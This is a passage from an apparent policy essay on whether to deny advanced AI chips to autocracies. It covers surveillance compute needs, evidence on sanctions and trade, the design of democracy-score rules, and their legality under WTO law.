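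Reading messages may not take many chips either. Suppose 10 million people each send 50 messages a day, of 30 tokens each (tokens are the short pieces into which a language model divides text). A model that uses 100 billion parameters needs about two operations per parameter for each token, so reading everything takes 3 × 10²¹ operations a day. That would take about 45 H100s. Reading the messages of China's 1.4 billion people at the same rate would take about 6,000, less than a tenth of Horinger's capacity.

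Limits on computing power are more likely to matter for interpreting video. For the same language model to describe the view from every camera in the city, at one frame a second and 1,000 tokens a frame, the police would need 25,000 H100s, half of the AI Diffusion Rule's limit for an entire country. They could use a smaller model or monitor only some of the cameras, but either would weaken the surveillance.

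A general shortage of chips may do little to protect dissidents. An autocratic government can decide who gets the available chips, and it can probably supply the police before universities and start-ups.

### The surveillance companies after 2019

The Entity List restricts surveillance more directly, because officials can name the companies that build surveillance systems. The eight Chinese companies that Washington listed over Xinjiang in October 2019 have had mixed results since. Hikvision's revenue grew from about 58 billion yuan in 2019 to about 92 billion in 2024, and iFlytek's more than doubled. SenseTime managed to sell shares in Hong Kong at the end of 2021, but its revenue then fell and it moved much of its business into generative AI.

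The listings didn't put Hikvision or iFlytek out of business, but these figures can't show how fast the listed companies would have grown without them. The United States also restricted some of the companies in other ways, including limits on American investment and on sales of their equipment in the United States. The revenue is only a rough guide to what the police were buying, because it includes ordinary products such as traffic cameras and classroom software.

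One reason is that the companies found other suppliers. iFlytek, for example, turned to Huawei's chips to train its language models. Chinese chip buyers have generally turned to other suppliers too. Huang has said that Nvidia once had 95 percent of the Chinese market, and the market researcher IDC estimated its share of AI chip shipments there at 34 percent in the first half of 2026.

Chinese buyers pay more for the same computing power when they switch from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the best version of Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, and roughly $40,000 for Nvidia's much faster B300. At those prices, Nvidia's chip offers about 3.4 times as much computing per dollar. This is a severe handicap for a company that wants to train a leading model. The city in the example would need about 250 of the Huawei chips, costing $5 million, or 50 of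 Nvidia's, costing $2 million. The extra $3 million is unlikely to deter a police force that can already afford 100,000 cameras.

Buyers outside China have also had a wide choice of suppliers. In Beraja and colleagues' records of the surveillance AI trade, weak democracies and autocracies made about two-thirds of their deals with companies that were neither American nor Chinese. A US refusal to sell would, on its own, have affected fewer than a tenth of the deals.

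South African police faced a similar American ban in the 1980s, and they too had other sources of computers. A ban can still matter when the supplier offers something others can't easily copy or provides continuing updates and repairs. Officials deciding whether to list a company would need to know which of its purchases fit that description.

### Do sanctions make autocracies more democratic?

The chip controls are too recent and too few for anyone to measure their effect on forms of government. The closest research is on economic sanctions, and political scientists disagree about it.

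Peksen and Drury (2010), in *Coercive or corrosive*, compared countries from 1972 to 2000 and found that sanctions significantly reduced democratic freedoms in the target country, both immediately and in the longer term, and that comprehensive sanctions did more damage than limited ones. In *Economic Sanctions and Political Repression* (2009), they found that repression increased as sanctions continued, even when the aim was political liberalisation. They argue that sanctions unintentionally strengthen a regime's means of coercion and give its leaders more reason to use them. Peksen made the same case in *The human rights effect of economic sanctions* (2023).

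*Are Democratic Sanctions Really Counterproductive?* (von Soest and Wahman, 2015) reports more hopeful findings. It uses a dataset of United Nations, American and European Union sanctions from 1990 to 2010, and separates sanctions aimed at democratic reform from those with other aims, such as stopping a weapons programme. Sanctions as a whole did not generally raise the level of democracy. But authoritarian countries under sanctions aimed at democratic reform tended to become more democratic, and the correlation was statistically significant.

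Von Soest and Wahman think democratic sanctions work mainly by making authoritarian rule less stable. Leaders under sanctions were more likely to lose power, and their countries were more likely to change their basic institutions. Their Weatherhead Center summary, *The Underestimated Effect of Democratic Sanctions*, adds that the changes often brought multi-party elections or more civilian control without producing full liberal democracy.

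The two sets of findings are partly compatible, because a ruler whose position is weakening may arrest more opponents and still be more likely to fall. The studies also cover different periods, and most of Peksen and Drury's data come from the Cold War, when a ruler under Western sanctions could often turn to Moscow for help.

It is difficult to tell whether sanctions cause rulers to fall or repression to worsen. Western governments often use sanctions to demand democracy after a coup or a fraudulent election, when the ruler may already be in trouble. Such rulers might be more likely to fall even without sanctions, which would make sanctions look more effective than they are. Sanctions can also look more harmful than they are if governments impose them just as a crackdown begins, because the repression that follows might have happened anyway.

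Results also seem to depend on the kind of autocracy. In *Autocracies and Economic Sanctions*, Peksen (2019) found that personalist regimes, in which one leader dominates, were about as likely as democracies to make concessions when sanctioned, perhaps because such regimes lack the institutions to withstand the costs. Military regimes and single-party regimes, a category that includes China and Vietnam, were less likely than democracies to concede.

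A regime can even use sanctions to its advantage. In *Sanctions can be counter-productive in instigating democratic reform in authoritarian regimes*, Grauvogel and von Soest (2015) studied the years 1990 to 2011 and found that sanctions strengthened rulers who managed to make them part of their claim to legitimacy. Chinese leaders could present chip controls as a foreign attempt to hold the country back, which would fit their campaign for self-sufficiency in chips.

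Chip controls cover one group of products, unlike most of the sanctions in these studies. They probably hurt ordinary people much less than comprehensive sanctions do, but they also put less pressure on the ruler. The United States doesn't use its controls to demand elections, so von Soest and Wahman's favourable result for sanctions used to demand democracy doesn't apply to them. A status test would be closer to those sanctions because it would give a government something to gain from democratic reform, though better access to chips is a small reward for risking the loss of power.

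### Does trade with democracies spread democracy?

If trade with democracies helps make countries democratic, refusing to trade could delay the change that supporters of a status test want. The best recent evidence that trade has this effect is *Economic Integration and the Transmission of Democracy* (Tabellini and Magistretti, 2025), which studied a large panel of countries from 1960 to 2015.

A simple comparison would not settle the question, because a country that is becoming democratic may start to trade more with other democracies. The economists therefore looked for changes in trade that had nothing to do with politics, and found them in the spread of air transport:

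1. Some pairs of countries have a fairly direct sea route between them, while others are close by air but far apart by sea.
2. As air transport improved relative to shipping, countries in the second group gained more from it.
3. The economists used this difference to predict how much each country's trade with democracies, and with non-democracies, would change over time.
4. They then checked whether the predicted changes in trade led to changes in democracy.

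The economists Magistretti and Tabellini found that closer trade with democracies raised countries' democracy scores, while trade with non-democracies had little effect. They also used public opinion surveys. Their slides on the research, *Economic Integration and Democracy* (2022), describe the effect on citizens' support for democracy as similar in size to the difference between China and Sweden. The effect was larger among young people and similar across income groups.

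In an earlier version of the study, Tabellini and Magistretti (2022) found that the effect came from imports rather than exports. This looks like direct evidence against denial, since an autocracy that can't buy American chips imports less from a democracy, though the finding may not carry over to AI for several reasons.

The effect was strongest for partners that traded more in cultural and consumer goods, and in goods that involve face-to-face contact. Tabellini and Magistretti think that good products from democracies make democracy look desirable. Someone who drives a Swedish car or watches an American film might draw that conclusion, but few people see the chips in a data centre. A chatbot is closer to the goods in the study because people use it every day, so the finding is a better argument against withholding access to models than against withholding chips.

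The study also measures the effect of trade as a whole, whereas a country that loses access to advanced chips can still import films, cars and medicines from democracies. Its estimates may also reflect business travel, tourism and the spread of ideas, which chip controls don't stop. However, they don't capture foreign investment, which is a large part of the Gulf deals.

Most imports are also of little use to the police, so trade could be good for democracy on average even if one kind of import, such as surveillance software, was bad for it, as Beraja and colleagues' results on elections hint.

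### Which reasons for denial hold up?

The evidence on computing power strengthens the argument that democracies should keep their lead over China. Huawei's output is low partly because Washington and its allies control memory and chipmaking tools, so denial does limit China's computing power. But this limit matters because China has the engineers, companies and money to use far more chips than it can get, which isn't true of most autocracies.

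The argument that denial weakens repression looks worse, at least for general-purpose chips, because a police force can run face recognition across a city on about a hundred chips and can get them from several places. Exporters who want to make repression harder would do better to focus on specialised surveillance products, the companies that make them, and the few uses that need tens of thousands of chips.

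The idea that denying technology can change regimes has the least support. The most favourable study examined sanctions that explicitly demanded democracy, and it found only a correlation.

The complicity argument does not depend on whether denial works. The worked example may even support it, because one of the argument's premises is that the seller can refuse at small cost. Nvidia would lose about $2 million by refusing to equip the city's police, which is trivial for a company of its size.

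## Could a regime-type rule be written, and would it be lawful?

A regime-type rule could be a single sentence requiring officials to refuse advanced AI chips to any state below a given democracy score. The drafters would have to choose which score to use, set the minimum, and decide what happens when a country falls below it after the chips have arrived. They would also have to defend the rule under world trade law, which mostly forbids export bans and unequal treatment of trading partners.

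### Ten countries, two ratings

V-Dem and Freedom House agree about Norway and North Korea, but they often disagree about countries in between. The table compares V-Dem's categories and electoral scores for 2025, from Nord and colleagues, with the current ratings in Freedom House's *Countries and Territories*.

| Country | V-Dem category | V-Dem electoral score (of 1) | Freedom House score (of 100) | Freedom House status |
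|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Electoral democracy | 0.78 | 73 | Free |
| United States | Electoral democracy | 0.74 | 81 | Free |
| Malaysia | Electoral democracy | 0.50 | 53 | Partly Free |
| Nigeria | Electoral democracy | 0.50 | 44 | Partly Free |
| Indonesia | Electoral autocracy | 0.46 | 56 | Partly Free |
| Singapore | Electoral autocracy | 0.43 | 48 | Partly Free |
| Hungary | Electoral autocracy | 0.42 | 65 | Partly Free |
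| India | Electoral autocracy | 0.38 | 62 | Partly Free |
| Turkey | Electoral autocracy | 0.29 | 32 | Not Free |
| Bangladesh | Closed autocracy | 0.20 | 44 | Partly Free |

Freedom House scores Hungary 21 points higher than Nigeria, but V-Dem classifies Nigeria as a democracy and Hungary as an autocracy. Nigeria and Bangladesh have the same Freedom House score but are two categories apart in V-Dem's classification. This is partly because Freedom House gives 60 of its 100 points to civil liberties, while V-Dem's categories depend first on elections, and Bangladesh had an unelected interim government at the end of 2025.

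The choice of rule decides which of the ten may buy:

- If only V-Dem's liberal democracies qualify, none of them may.
- If only states that Freedom House rates Free qualify, Brazil and the United States may.
- If all V-Dem democracies qualify, Malaysia and Nigeria join them.
- If the rule excludes only Not Free states, everyone but Turkey may buy.
- If it excludes only closed autocracies, everyone but Bangladesh may buy.

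The last two rules would bar different countries, although they look equally mild. The bigger problem is that the closed-autocracy rule would bar Jordan but not Russia or Iran, which V-Dem classes as electoral autocracies. Barring those two would require a separate security control.

The American rating would matter if the Dutch government applied such a rule to exports of chipmaking machines. It may not matter under an American rule, because American exporters don't need a licence to sell at home. Nord and colleagues place the United States 51st of 179 on the Liberal Democracy Index, between Slovakia and Greece. They classify it as an electoral democracy, along with Britain and Canada, but note that all three could belong among the liberal democracies. The worst American decline was in Congress's power to check the president, which fell by a third on V-Dem's measure in 2025. V-Dem reassesses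 elections only in years that have them, so the November 2026 midterms will first count in the 2027 report.

Freedom House also recorded a decline. It lowered the American score by three points, to the lowest since it began publishing 100-point scores in 2002, but still rates the country Free. Under a strict rule, whether a Dutch official refused exports to the United States would depend on which of the two sources the official used.

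Changing the cutoff within one source also has large effects. Raising V-Dem's cutoff between democracy and autocracy from 0.5 to 0.6 would exclude 13 democracies, including Kenya, Moldova and Mongolia. Lowering it to 0.4 would let in about 15 autocracies, including Mexico, Singapore and Hungary.

Small errors matter most near the line between democracy and autocracy. Malaysia, Nigeria and Zambia all round to 0.50, but V-Dem counts Zambia as an autocracy. It regards 21 countries as uncertain, so the true number of democracies could be from 74 to 95. In a commentary printed with the report, four of V-Dem's principal investigators call the breakpoints between categories "arbitrary". Freedom House can put countries with the same score in different categories because it weights political rights and civil liberties separately. Turkey and Pakistan both score 32, but only Pakistan is Partly Free.

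V-Dem also recalculates its scores for all past years with each new edition, so a country that qualified on the day of the sale might be scored a year later as not having qualified. A workable rule would therefore specify the edition in force when the exporter applied.

### A democracy score in American aid

The United States has used democracy scores as a formal condition for aid. Its Millennium Challenge Corporation, which Congress created in 2004, gives poorer countries large grants called compacts. Each year the agency fills in a scorecard for every country in its income range, using data from outside organisations, and a board chaired by the Secretary of State then chooses the recipients. No other aid agency had adopted a similar method, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Millennium Challenge Corporation* (2018).

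The Center for Global Development's *A Quick Look at MCC's New Scorecards* explains that, for years, a country needed to pass a corruption indicator, at least half of all the indicators, and one of two Freedom House democracy scores to pass the MCC scorecard. To pass a democracy score, it needed more than 17 of 40 points for political rights or more than 25 of 60 for civil liberties.

The agency changed the test in October 2025. Under the Millennium Challenge Corporation's *Selection Criteria and Methodology Report for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), a country passes if it meets three conditions:

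- It passes at least 11 of the 22 indicators.
- It scores above 25 of 60 for Personal Freedom.
- It either beats the median for its income group on corruption or scores above 17 of 40 for Government Accountability.

The pass marks of 17 and 25 have not changed, but the scores are now based on new data. The Millennium Challenge Corporation's *Guide to the MCC Scorecard Indicators for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) gives the formula for Personal Freedom as 16.16 × V + 37.24, where V is a World Bank index of political voice that runs from about −2.5 to 2.5. A country clears the pass mark of 25 with any V above roughly −0.76, well below the middle of the scale.

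Government Accountability is the average of two converted ratings, one for bribery risk and one for political institutions, so a good rating on the first can offset a bad rating on the second. Under the agency's formulas, a country that scores only 4 out of 10 for its political institutions still passes if its bribery risk is below about 50 out of 100.

Neither version of the criteria required free elections. A country once did not have to pass on political rights if it passed on civil liberties, and it now does not have to pass on Government Accountability if it does well enough on corruption. Devex's *Millennium Challenge Corporation changes country selection criteria* describes the 2025 changes as a loosening, notably on corruption.

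The board can also depart from the scorecard. In its first year it chose Georgia, which had failed the corruption test but had just had a peaceful revolution, and passed over Vietnam, a one-party state that had met the numerical standard. It later approved compacts with Jordan and Morocco, two monarchies that V-Dem classifies as closed autocracies. Such cases are unusual, and the Center for Global Development finds that the vast majority of countries the board selected had passed the scorecard.

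*Weathering the storm* (Saldinger, 2025) reports that the Millennium Challenge Corporation had a turbulent 2025 but was steadier by the end of it. In December 2025 the board chose Ecuador to develop a compact. The agency's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* (2026) requests $609 million and proposes cancelling $385 million in earlier funding. The board now also considers whether a grant would advance "America First priorities", so democracy scores compete with more openly national aims than before.

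### When the buyer's country slips

Suppose the 5,000 chips go to a country that scores 0.55, and two years later it scores 0.45. The exporting government can refuse the next order and cancel licenses for chips not yet shipped. It can also stop the seller from providing repairs and software updates. But it could recover the chips only with the help of a government that has just become less accountable, or disable them only if they had an off switch, which few buyers would accept in advance.

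Aid is easier to withdraw than chips because the donor pays in instalments. The Millennium Challenge Corporation ended its compacts with Madagascar in 2009 and Mali in 2012 after coups, and cut part of Nicaragua's in 2009 after a flawed local election. Once chips are delivered, the exporter has nothing comparable to withhold until the buyer needs new ones.

Annual scores are too slow to reflect coups promptly. V-Dem publishes each March on the previous calendar year, so a coup in January 2026 would not affect its scores until March 2027. The American aid agency's data are even older. When its board met in December 2025, the Personal Freedom scores described 2023. The delay also hurts countries that improve. Bangladesh had scheduled an election for February 2026, but a rule tied to V-Dem's March 2026 report would have kept it among the closed autocracies for another year.

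A separate coup clause would help, and American aid law already has one. The Millennium Challenge Corporation (2026) lists Burkina Faso, Mali, Myanmar, Niger and Sudan among the countries it bars from aid. But officials can avoid using the clause. When Egypt's army removed an elected president in 2013, the Obama administration decided it didn't have to say whether this was a coup. Soldiers took power in Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau in late 2025, and in August 2026 the agency still listed both as candidates for aid, to the extent "consistent with law".

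Cutting a country off at its first bad score could also penalize a temporary decline. Nord and colleagues report that about 70 percent of democratic declines in the current worldwide wave later reversed, often around the first election. A drafter could allow for this by setting two thresholds, so that a country qualifies at 0.55 and loses eligibility only after two years below 0.45. Malaysia and Zambia would then stop gaining and losing eligibility over tiny changes in their scores. But a country that fell from 0.78 to 0.46 could keep buying chips throughout its decline.

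### Score, judgement or points?

A fixed score is the most predictable design, because a company in Jakarta can look up Indonesia's score before it orders anything. It is also fair between countries, since it treats a friendly government the same as a rival with the same score. But it is crude, because it doesn't distinguish between buyers within a country.

A rule based on a numerical score shifts the opportunities for abuse to the people who produce the score. In 2021 the World Bank ended *Doing Business*, an influential ranking also used in the American aid scorecards, after investigators reported that the Bank's leaders had pressed staff to improve China's result. V-Dem would face similar pressure if a small change in a country's score affected access to billions of dollars' worth of chips. A government can also keep the passing score but change what the test measures, as the United States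 did with its aid test.

Official discretion works better in a case like Bangladesh, where the number is clearly out of date. But it is much less predictable, and a refused buyer can't easily show that officials treated a similar buyer better. Sweden has this problem because it weighs democracy against defence needs in secret. Discretion is also the design that officials can most easily use to favour an ally.

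Whether a points system is a compromise depends largely on the weights. Suppose officials award up to 40 points for the country's V-Dem score, 30 for the buyer's record and 30 for inspections, and require 60 to pass. If the allied monarchy scores 0.10, it gets 4 points for democracy, and its cloud firm can still reach 64 with a clean record and full inspections. If officials instead assign 50 points to democracy and 50 to everything else, the firm can get at most 55, which is below the threshold. The second version is in effect a status test, though few outsiders would notice the change.

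Combining a score with judgement is probably the least bad option, provided that officials use their judgement mainly to refuse sales. They could refuse a buyer in a country that passes, but would have to publish a waiver, with reasons, before approving a buyer in a country that fails. The published waivers would show legislators how often officials favoured allies, though they would not prevent it.

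### Equal treatment and export bans

No country has a right to American aid, so the Millennium Challenge Corporation can choose recipients by democracy score without breaking a trade rule. But members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have promised not to restrict trade with one another, including chip exports, except for listed reasons.

Suppose the United States adopts this rule: no advanced AI chips may go to any closed autocracy on V-Dem's latest list. American law would probably allow it, since the export control statute permits controls for foreign policy reasons and largely keeps licensing decisions out of the courts. Of the 35 closed autocracies on the list, about two dozen belong to the WTO, including China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. Any of them could complain under two main provisions of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the WTO's core treaty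 on goods:

- **Equal treatment.** Under Article I, an advantage that a member gives to goods destined for one country must go "immediately and unconditionally" to like goods destined for every other member. If chips can go to India, they must be able to go to Vietnam on the same terms.
- **No export bans.** Article XI forbids prohibitions and restrictions on exports, other than duties and taxes.

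Licensing can break Article XI even when the exporter eventually gets permission. In 1988 a panel ruled on Japan's controls on semiconductors, which Japan had adopted under an agreement with the United States. It found that delays of up to three months in issuing export licences were themselves an unlawful restriction. An outright ban would be a much plainer breach. (Renting out computing power is a service, which comes under a different treaty and depends more on what each member has promised.)

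The United States would therefore need an exception.

### Could public morals justify the ban?

Article XX allows measures that are "necessary to protect public morals". WTO judges have read this broadly. In 2014 they accepted that Europeans' concern for animal welfare could justify a ban on seal products, even though much of the hunting took place abroad. A government whose public doesn't want the country's companies to equip secret police could surely make a similar claim.

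Necessity is harder to prove. Judges ask how much the measure contributes to its aim and whether something less restrictive would work as well. Vietnam could argue that a ban on sales to police forces and their contractors would be less restrictive, because its hospitals could still buy chips. It could also argue that a ban on the whole country would contribute little, because a city's police can run face recognition on about a hundred chips and buy them from another supplier. The United States would answer that it can't see what happens inside a data centre, which is its best argument for a countrywide ban. It lost on necessity in 2020, when a WTO panel rejected its public-morals defence of tariffs on Chinese goods because it had not shown how the tariffs served the moral aim.

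Article XX also forbids arbitrary discrimination between countries in similar conditions. The European seal ban failed this test because of how its exceptions worked. A government that banned exports to closed autocracies would have to explain why it spared electoral autocracies whose police do the same things. If the United States adopted such a ban but exempted the United Arab Emirates as a military partner, the moral defence would probably fail.

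### Does concern for democracy count as an emergency?

In a few situations, Article XXI lets a member take action that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. Two of these could apply to chips. One covers trade in goods that directly or indirectly supplies a military establishment. The other covers action in wartime "or other emergency in international relations".

The United States has long argued that each government alone decides whether the exception applies. That view had some early support. In 1949 Czechoslovakia, by then under communist rule, complained about American export licensing, and the treaty's members rejected the complaint by 17 votes to 1. But in 2019 a WTO panel, ruling on Russia's restrictions on Ukrainian goods in transit, held that panels can check whether one of the listed situations exists. It found that an emergency existed between the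 two countries, but said that political differences between members are not enough by themselves to count as one.

A WTO dispute over Hong Kong tested this directly. After Beijing imposed a national security law there in 2020, President Trump declared that the territory was no longer autonomous enough to be treated separately from China. American customs officials then required goods made in Hong Kong to be labelled "China". Hong Kong, a WTO member in its own right, complained that goods from other members could carry those members' own names. The United States replied that the loss of freedom and democracy in Hong Kong threatened US essential security interests.

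The panel ruled for Hong Kong in December 2022. It accepted that the United States and other governments were deeply concerned about human rights there, but held that an emergency meant a breakdown or near-breakdown in relations between the parties, and that the situation had not become that grave. On this reading, repression inside a country counts only through its effect on that country's relations with others.

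The hypothetical chip ban would do badly under the same test. American relations with Saudi Arabia and the Emirates are nowhere near breaking down, since both are defence partners. The argument about military supply would work better for China, where the United States can point to the army's interest in AI. But a rule that covers Eswatini and omits Russia doesn't look like it is about military supply. Following regime type more closely would further weaken the drafters' security defence.

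A government that wanted a firmer legal basis could ask the other WTO members for a waiver. They granted one in 2003 for bans on trade in rough diamonds with countries outside a certification scheme meant to stop rebels from financing wars. But members normally decide by consensus, so the excluded autocracies could block a waiver for chips.

### Would anyone enforce the law?

China filed a WTO complaint against the American chip controls in December 2022, nine days before the Hong Kong ruling. It alleged breaches of the rules on equal treatment and export restrictions, among others. The United States answered that national security questions did not belong in WTO dispute settlement. China did not ask for a panel in the following two years. It may have seen little to gain from a ruling that Washington could block, and it also invokes national security to justify its own export controls.

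At present, a losing party can easily block a WTO panel ruling by appealing it. The ruling has no binding force while an appeal is pending, and the Appellate Body has too few members to hear one. It needs three, but the United States has refused to approve new members since 2017, under presidents of both parties, and there have been too few since December 2019. The United States appealed the Hong Kong ruling in January 2023 and said it would keep the labelling requirement. The appeal is still pending.

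If Vietnam won a case against the hypothetical ban, Washington could do the same. China can retaliate without a ruling, as it did in December 2024 when it banned exports to the United States of gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers use.

The other suppliers are more exposed to a binding ruling. The European Union, Japan and China have all joined an interim arrangement under which arbitrators hear appeals in disputes between members. If the Netherlands or Japan refused to export chipmaking machines to China on the ground that China is a closed autocracy, China could pursue the case to a binding decision. Both governments would be safer relying on the security reasons they already give.
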